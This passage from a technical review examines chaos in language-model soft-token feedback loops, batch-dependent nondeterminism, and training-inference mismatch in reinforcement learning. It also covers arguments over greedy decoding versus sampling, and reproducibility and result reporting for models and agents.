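The most detailed map covers 262,144 combinations of temperature and steering strength, and 30% of them were chaotic. But Jones chose that region after seeing where the chaos was. Over a much wider range, 7% of settings were chaotic with the standard prompt, and between 5.9% and 14.9% were chaotic across 22 variations of the prompt and starting state. Even a prompt of one random vector produced chaos. Temperature alone was enough to produce chaos in eleven of fourteen dense models tested on regular grids.

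Increasing a model's size does not reliably remove chaos. Llama-3.3-70B was chaotic in 21% of a selected region, while Qwen2.5-72B had only six confirmed chaotic settings out of 1,024.

The size of the Jacobian at a single step is a poor guide to whether a feedback loop is chaotic. In one map, a single step stretched the most sensitive direction about twentyfold in a typical chaotic setting and thirteenfold in a typical periodic one. Nearby trajectories in the chaotic settings moved apart by a factor of only about 1.35 per step, because the sensitive directions of successive steps don't line up. In a small sample, it took about twenty consecutive steps to distinguish chaotic settings from periodic ones.

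The text can also look periodic when the underlying probabilities are chaotic. In one run, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token sequence for 2,000 steps, but the probabilities never repeated. At one position in the sequence, the most probable token's probability varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254.

### Period doubling

Many simple systems reach chaos through period doubling. In the map r·x(1 − x), raising r makes a resting point split into a cycle of two values, then four, then eight, and so on until the motion becomes chaotic. The intervals of r between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.6692, known as Feigenbaum's constant, which also appears in a large class of other systems.

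Jones found a period-doubling sequence in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It starts with a cycle of three soft tokens whose most probable words are a blank line, "The" and "existence". As the steering strength changes, the period doubles to 6, 12, 24 and so on, and Jones followed nine doublings. The ratios of successive intervals in steering strength between doublings were 14.93, 3.12, 4.50, 4.62, 4.66, 4.667 and 4.6688.

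This is some of the strongest evidence in the paper, since random rounding noise would not be expected to produce that constant. It also suggests that a system with 896 dimensions can behave almost as if it had one. Along the later cycles, nearly every direction shrinks so fast that only one still affects the system's behavior.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

A repeating cycle can also disappear when it meets an unstable partner cycle, an event called a fold. Just beyond the fold the loop still slows down where the cycle used to be. Let u be the position along the one direction that matters and ε the distance of the setting from the fold. One trip around the former cycle then changes u to

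u + aε + bu².

The model's first and second derivatives determine a and b, so neither has to be fitted to the measured times. For the two-token cycle "is it", the product ab is about 123. At ε = 0.00001, the formula predicts 71 trips to cross the slow region, and the model took 71.

Jones used that fold in developing the method, so four others provide a fairer test. Jones ran two rounds of 24 passages on them, recording the forecasts before each round. A version of the formula that treats the motion as continuous came within one trip of the measured time in 42 of the 48 cases. All six misses were at the same fold, where the passages were 3% to 5% shorter than predicted.

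The score slightly overstates the method's accuracy. In the first round, this version was only the secondary forecast, and the main one missed in one of 24 cases. Several of those forecasts were for five trips or fewer, which makes it easy to come within one. The second round was harder because every forecast was at least eight trips, and the method was right in 18 of 24 cases. The longest forecast in that round was 154.7 trips at each of the two folds. The model took 155 at one and 149 at the other, which was the largest miss.

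### What the proofs establish

Ordinary calculations, even in FP64, can't prove that a cycle exists, because every operation can round its result. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the exact value. If an interval calculation shows that a small box of states must contain a solution, the result holds despite the rounding.

Jones used this method to prove that the full Qwen2.5-0.5B network has an attracting cycle of eight steps at one setting. At another setting, it has both an attracting cycle of two steps and one of three. The same model with the same prompt, temperature and steering can therefore end up writing "is it" forever or "The existence" forever, depending on the starting vector. The proofs depend on the software being correct, and the regions they guarantee around the cycles are extremely small.

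All three proofs concern periodic cycles, and none proves chaos. A continuous map of a line with a cycle of three must also have non-repeating orbits, but this well-known theorem does not extend to 896 dimensions. The evidence for chaos is the measured exponents and the long runs.

### Changing only the batch

Jones tested the effect of rounding by running the same FP64 loops twice from identical starting states, changing only how the program grouped them into batches. The table shows how many pairs of runs diverged by more than 1%.

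| Model | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the smallest model, the text itself diverged between runs in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops and 7 of the 192 periodic ones. When Jones kept the matrix shapes fixed, every pair of runs was identical to the last bit, so the batch had caused the differences.

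The timing also fits exponential growth. A relative difference of 10⁻¹⁵ that grows at a rate of 0.3 per step should reach 1% after ln(10¹³)/0.3, or about 100 steps. In the chaotic loops, the actual time was typically 0.91 times the predicted time. Differences that Jones deliberately added also grew as predicted. Ordinary text still lacks this kind of test. One control failed, since more than 10% of the periodic loops also separated after added differences of 10⁻⁹ or more, perhaps because they had moved to a different cycle.

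In BF16, the two runs separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, whether periodic or chaotic. Disagreement between two batches is therefore not evidence of chaos at this commonly used precision. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this difference, but a chaotic loop would still magnify others, such as those between two types of GPU.

Jones also connected two copies of the loop, so that each received a mixture of its own soft token and the other's. In theory, a small difference between them grows at the rate λ + ln|1 − 2c|, where λ is the exponent of a single loop and c is the share taken from the other copy. The measured rates were within 0.051 per step of this prediction. In the least chaotic of three settings, an exchange of about 5% was enough to keep the copies together. This setup is closer to the mechanism that Islam and colleagues proposed for multi-agent failures,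 because the copies exchange vectors instead of words. However, two copies of one small loop are much simpler than a working group of agents.

### Soft Thinking on real problems

A method that answers questions has a growing context and eventually stops, so Jones tested separately whether batch size affects its answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 256 GSM8K problems using Soft Thinking at its published settings, first in batches of 16 and then in batches of 8. The answer changed on 21% of problems. When both runs received the same soft tokens, recorded from an earlier run, 6% changed, so most of the effect came through the feedback.

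However, the model solved only 22% to 30% of the problems in this test. With ordinary written reasoning, it solved 89%, and the batch changed 2.3% of the answers. When the same procedure fed back only the most probable token, the batch changed 17.6% of the answers, which is not clearly different from the 21% with soft tokens. Soft tokens may therefore matter less than how poorly the procedure suits this model.

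Three stronger reasoning models, which solved 74% to 90% of the problems, gave similar results. The batch changed 14.5% to 28.9% of their answers with Soft Thinking and 10.2% to 21.5% with ordinary sampled reasoning. Nearly all the changes were on problems where at least one run hit its length limit. Among problems where both runs finished, the batch changed 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers and none of 477 sampled ones. A cut-off answer depends on where the model was in its reasoning when it ran out of tokens, so these results provide little evidence about reasoning that finishes.

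Temperature had a large effect in a simpler test, which used a short version of the method to give Qwen2.5-0.5B 96 additions. At a temperature of 1, the model got only 23 right, and the batch changed 56% of its answers. At about 2.5, the model got 90 right, and the batch changed none of its answers.

### Models that repeat their layers

Another kind of loop repeats layers before the model produces a token. Tomihari and Karakida calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent of looped attention models over 16 rounds. The exponent was slightly positive, at around 0.1, when a model solved Sudoku puzzles well, and 0.196 in a version trained on a small collection of text. Over that many rounds, an exponent of 0.1 multiplies a small difference by about 5, and an exponent of 0.196 multiplies it by about 23.

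Sixteen rounds are too few to establish chaos. Better evidence comes from running a loop for thousands of rounds with and without a small random change, because the two paths separated exponentially. The evidence linking such exponents, which measure the rate of separation, to accuracy is weaker. Models without normalization, and those designed to settle, performed worse, but they were too unstable to train fully and received only one pass through the data. The looped attention layer also lacks the feed-forward blocks, position information and masking of a normal language model.

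Recurrent-depth language models have a more complete feedback loop. In Huginn, for example, a shared block repeatedly updates a hidden state while the encoded prompt stays fixed (*Looped Transformers*, 2026). *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats reasoning as finished when the hidden state reaches a stable fixed point, because further repetitions no longer change it.

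Jones found convergence and an oscillating instability in Huginn, but no chaos. According to *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), noise in Huginn is multiplied by 0.892 with each repetition, which would leave less than 3% of it after 32 repetitions. In another recurrent model the factor was between 1.05 and 1.07, so noise grew slightly each time.

A model that fails to settle isn't necessarily chaotic either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many looped models settle into a constant cycle, and that unstable ones perform poorly when run for more repetitions than in training. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) also lists reports of orbits and slow drifts, and says it is unclear whether this motion helps the computation or just delays its end.

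Looped models that perform equally well can behave differently. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained fifteen tiny networks to decide whether a signal was positive or negative, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. As the signal grew stronger, the resting state for the wrong answer vanished in a fold bifurcation in some networks, began to oscillate in others and survived in others. The outcome depended mostly on the random starting weights. None showed period doubling.

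### What carries over to ordinary generation

The term p(1 − p) also determines how strongly noise in the logits changes a token's probability in ordinary generation. The repeated magnification does not apply to ordinary generation, because it depends on feeding the changed probabilities back into the model.

Random sampling would probably destroy the detailed structure. When Jones replaced the exact average with the average of eight sampled embeddings, the time the loop spent near a vanished cycle fell from 120 steps to 7.8. A longer memory makes chaos more common. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at about a third of the tested temperatures when it read only its last soft token, and at more than four fifths when it read the last 8 or 16. These windows had a fixed length, whereas the context grows in ordinary generation.

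Jones also found that a chaotic loop did not detectably predict worse ordinary answers after accounting for problem difficulty. When Qwen2.5-7B multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers using normal sampling, it was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts for which its soft-token loop was chaotic, but those problems were also harder. The adjusted difference was 0.15 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero.

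## What exact repeatability is good for and what it leaves unsolved

Batch-invariant kernels make a server's answers repeatable, but they leave the top two tokens as close together as before.

### Repeatable answers and stable answers

A system is repeatable if the same input always produces the same output. It is stable if a negligible change to the input leaves the output, or at least its meaning, unchanged.

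When Thinking Machines ran a prompt about Feynman 1,000 times, a different batch was enough to change the word at token 103, so two continuations must have been nearly tied there. Batch-invariant kernels made every run produce the same word, but the two continuations were still nearly tied.

Suppose the winner's margin with those kernels is 0.05, and an extra space in the prompt raises the runner-up by 0.1 relative to the winner. A thousand runs of the edited prompt would then also match each other, but all would produce the other continuation. Both prompts would pass a repeatability test, but better kernels can't prevent this kind of sensitivity to small prompt changes.

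A system can also be stable without being repeatable. In tests by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o often reworded its replies to questions about following directions but almost never changed its answers.

### Debugging and audits

Developers who change a serving program need to know whether they have also changed its results. If the program is exactly repeatable, they can compare its output before and after the change, and even one different bit means that the results have changed. Otherwise their tests must allow small differences, and will miss a bug whose effect is within that tolerance. Thinking Machines criticises the habit of raising the tolerance when a test fails and assuming that the difference isn't caused by a real bug.

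Repeatability also helps with rare failures. If an error occurs in one run out of a thousand, a developer may need a thousand more runs to see it again, but only one with exact replay. An auditor can also check whether a recorded answer came from a given model and prompt, provided the operator has kept the weights, the software and the same type of hardware. Replay doesn't show whether a slightly different question would have received the same answer.

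### Two sets of probabilities in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Usually a fast serving program such as vLLM writes the answers one token at a time, and a separate training program then processes each finished answer in one pass to calculate how the weights should change. Both programs use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so they give the same tokens slightly different probabilities.

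Let μ(y) be the probability of answer y in the serving program and π(y) its probability in the training program. The training program should average

R(y) · ∇log π(y)

over answers drawn from π. Here R(y) is the score, and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more probable. But the answers come from μ, which biases the average. Importance weighting corrects the bias by multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y).

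This ratio is a product over all the tokens in an answer, so it becomes more extreme as answers get longer. If the log probabilities differ by 0.01 per token, in random directions, the differences over 8,000 tokens typically add up to about 0.01 × √8,000 = 0.9, so the answer's two probabilities differ by a factor of 2.4. If the differences per token were an eighth as large, the factor would be only 1.12. Because a few extreme ratios can dominate an update, developers often cap them or discard their answers, which brings back some bias.

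Thinking Machines trained a Qwen2.5-VL model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, at about the time the divergence between the two programs' probabilities jumped. With importance weighting as the correction, training was smooth and the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. The third run used identical arithmetic in both programs and no correction. The divergence was exactly 0 throughout, and training was again smooth. Importance weighting and identical arithmetic each prevented the collapse in this experiment.

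### FP16 as a cure

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler remedy, which is to switch both programs from BF16 to FP16 without changing their kernels. FP16 rounds more finely, so the two programs' results differ less. The mismatch between the probabilities they gave to whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

BF16 became the standard for training because it has a wider range than FP16, which rounds a gradient as small as 0.00000001 to zero. The usual solution in FP16 is loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor such as 1,024 before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. Qi and colleagues argue that a model's numbers have already settled into a manageable range by the time reinforcement learning starts, so FP16's extra precision is worth more than BF16's extra range.

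To test this, they chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a small DeepSeek model solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy close to 100%. They tried several methods in two training frameworks.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common algorithm, without correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
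| GRPO with a correction for each token | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a correction for each whole answer | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance weighting | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

With FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Training in BF16 also became stable when the serving program ran in FP32, but generating answers then took nearly three times as long. The extra precision helped by making the training and serving programs agree. It did not itself make the model better at mathematics, since before any training the model's scores on two competition benchmarks were about the same in all three formats.

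Qi and colleagues add that a correction can't fix everything, because it optimises the model for the training program's probabilities, while users receive answers from the serving program. They also acknowledge that very large models might overflow FP16's range.

### What later work found

Later experiments confirm that FP16 reduces the mismatch, but they don't show that it always prevents a collapse. *Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports that switching Qwen3-4B from BF16 to FP16 reduced the average difference in log probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016, close to the eightfold reduction expected from FP16's finer rounding. The reward became positive after about 15 steps with FP16 and 30 with BF16, but both runs ended with nearly the same reward.

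*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found a smaller mismatch with FP16. Switching to FP16 and fixing the rounding of log probabilities together stopped the model's choices from becoming steadily less varied during training. The comparison tested both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much FP16 contributed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, disagree that number formats are the root of the problem. They report that switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch and the gradients grew together, and accuracy collapsed at around step 300. Using a tenth of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, kept the mismatch small for much longer. A smaller learning rate doesn't change how the hardware rounds, so the mismatch must also depend on how training changes the weights. They hypothesize that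 late in training the weights reach values at which the model magnifies rounding errors more.

Their remedy is to start halving the learning rate some time after answers suddenly become longer. In their runs, average answer length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. According to their theoretical bound, the gradient error grows at most with the square of the length, so an answer three times as long could have up to nine times the error.

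The two groups also reported conflicting results on corrections. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, correcting each token failed, but correcting whole answers did not. In those by Zhang and colleagues, only a capped correction for each token prevented collapse. The models, data and settings differed, so neither result is a general rule.

Practical advice is divided as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends BF16 for reinforcement learning because loss scaling often fails when gradients are erratic, but it gives no measurements. In mixture-of-experts models, the choice of experts can also differ between the generation and training programs. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a method that records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them in training.

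Identical arithmetic, which DeepSeek-V4's kernels also provide, removes the mismatch however the weights change. It is not known whether this would also prevent the collapses that Zhang and colleagues observed, because noisy gradients can have other causes.

### The case against a single deterministic answer

In January 2026, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argued in *Stochastic CHAOS* against making exact repeatability the default goal. They point out that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and greedy decoding shows only one of them. The others may include correct solutions, signs of uncertainty or harmful text, so someone who sees only the greedy answer can underestimate both what a model can do and what can go wrong.

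Greedy decoding may not return the model's most common answer. Suppose a model begins a solution in one of three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first always leads to a wrong result and the other two always lead to the right one. Greedy decoding picks the first, so it is always wrong, while a random sample is right 60% of the time and a majority vote over nine samples is right 73% of the time.

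The paper compares greedy answers with several samples at a temperature of about 0.7. These are some of its figures:

| Test and model | Greedy | Several samples | Scoring of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept after rewording questions, GPT-4o | 75–84% | 87–93% | Majority of 10 |
| Summaries that meet every instruction, Llama 3 | 48% | 64% | Best of 8 |
| Reasoning problems solved, DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | Any of 16 correct |
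| Harmful requests that succeed, Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | Any of 8 harmful |

In another test, on recognising sentiment and sarcasm, a majority vote over 16 samples typically scored 8 to 22 points higher than greedy decoding.

These figures are weak evidence. The reasoning results are captioned as "simulated" values, the caption for the harmful requests mentions "our simulations", and a chart of the sentiment results is labeled "Placeholder". One caption gives a range of 0.89 to 0.96 for Llama 3 8B's scores but includes 0.80 and 0.86 among them. The list of tested models also includes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta never released.

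Even if the figures were measurements, the comparisons would favour sampling, because they allow it many attempts and greedy decoding only one. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 answers is correct is especially generous because one of the three reasoning benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, which random guessing would almost always get right at least once in 16 attempts. The summary test picks the best of eight summaries by the same criteria it then scores them on, including a comparison with a human-written summary. A majority vote is fairer because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it still takes many times as much computation as greedy decoding.

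The argument about safety holds up better, because it relies on simple probability. If a single sample is harmful with probability q, at least one of k independent samples is harmful with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 0.01 and k = 16, this is 15%. A greedy test would show no risk if the greedy answer were harmless, so greedy testing is a poor way to check the safety of any product that samples its answers, particularly one that lets users try again.

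Joshi and colleagues also claim that greedy decoding misses a larger share of the risk in more capable models. In their table, the greedy failure rate falls from 30% to 3% across the five models from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill, while sampling adds a nearly constant 25 to 27 percentage points. The missed share therefore rises because greedy failures become rarer.

### Greedy decoding is not the same as deterministic arithmetic

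These experiments all compare greedy decoding with random sampling, not deterministic kernels with ordinary ones, and random sampling can also be exactly repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the output of a sampling step is a draw from a distribution until the random numbers are fixed. Once the state of the random number generator, the weights, the context and the numerical environment are all fixed, the output is a deterministic function of its inputs.

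A researcher with batch-invariant kernels could draw 16 answers using seeds 1 to 16. The answers would vary as much as ordinary samples, and if the eleventh were harmful, running seed 11 again would reproduce it exactly. Deterministic arithmetic therefore makes it easier to study the distribution of answers that Joshi and colleagues care about.

Rounding noise is also a poor substitute for sampling. The background temperatures Messina and Scotta estimated for hosted models were at most about a tenth of the temperature used in *Stochastic CHAOS*, and the noise depends on other people's requests rather than the model's uncertainty.

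One of the paper's objections does apply to repeatable systems. If an attacker finds a prompt that produces harmful text, a deterministic server will return that text every time. The operator can reduce this problem by having the server choose and record a new seed for each request. The operator can then replay any answer, but the attacker can't count on getting the same one again. This doesn't help if the harmful answer is very probable.

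Joshi and colleagues accept exact determinism for regression tests, forensic analysis, scientific audits and some reinforcement learning, and they recommend fixed seeds for evaluation. Their dispute with Thinking Machines is therefore narrower than suggested by the paper's subtitle, in which deterministic inference "kills". They argue reasonably against judging a model by one greedy answer but offer little argument against repeatable kernels.

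### Agents depend on a changing world

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the result of each action, which feeds into the next step, depends on both the action and the state of the outside world at the time.

Suppose a customer-support agent handles the same refund request twice, with the same seed and identical arithmetic. Both times it makes the same call to the order database, but the parcel is in transit during the first run and has arrived by the second, an hour later. The model then receives different prompts, so it may offer a refund in one run and refuse it in the other. No kernel could make the runs agree, because both compute correctly and the difference comes from the database's response.

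Variation can also enter at several points that a seed does not control. A search may retrieve different documents, the agent's memory may have changed, or a provider may have updated the model. A slow reply can trigger a time-out and send the program down a different path, even if the model's output was the same.

Developers can still repeat a run by recording everything the model received, including documents, tool results and the time, and playing it back. They can also run the agent against a frozen copy of the database or website. Recordings work well for finding out why an agent did something, but less well for testing a new version, which may make a tool call that has no recorded result. A frozen copy can return a result for the new call, but it doesn't show how the agent handles live data.

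Hydari and Iqbal also distinguish the level where variation starts from the level where it matters. A different token may change only the wording of a message, or it may change who gets a refund. Comparing transcripts doesn't distinguish these cases, so tests of agents also need to record actions and final outcomes.

### Reporting a result

A score from a single run doesn't show how much luck contributed. Joshi and colleagues recommend fixing the sampling method, the seeds and the number of samples, and reporting means with uncertainty intervals.

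Suppose a model scores 61%, 64%, 62%, 65% and 63% in five runs with different seeds on the same 500 questions. The mean is 63% and the standard deviation is 1.6 points, so the standard error is 1.6/√5, or 0.7 points. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, so the result is 63% ± 2 points.

This interval covers only the variation between runs. If the result is meant to apply to similar questions in general, the choice of questions adds uncertainty too. With 500 independent questions and a score of 63%, the standard error from this choice is about 2.2 points, and more runs on the same questions won't reduce it.

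Five greedy runs on a deterministic server produce the same score, so their standard deviation is zero. This confirms that the server is repeatable, but it doesn't show how much the score depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed, the wording of the prompt or the number of GPUs. Measuring that requires varying at least one of these choices between runs, and the report should name what varied.

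It should also describe the set-up in enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

- the exact model version and number format
- the type and number of GPUs, the batch size, the software version and whether a deterministic mode was on
- the prompt, temperature, seeds and length limit
- for a hosted model, the provider, the dates and any settings that the service ignored
- for an agent, the tools, the state of the data at the start, and whether the tools were live, recorded or simulated
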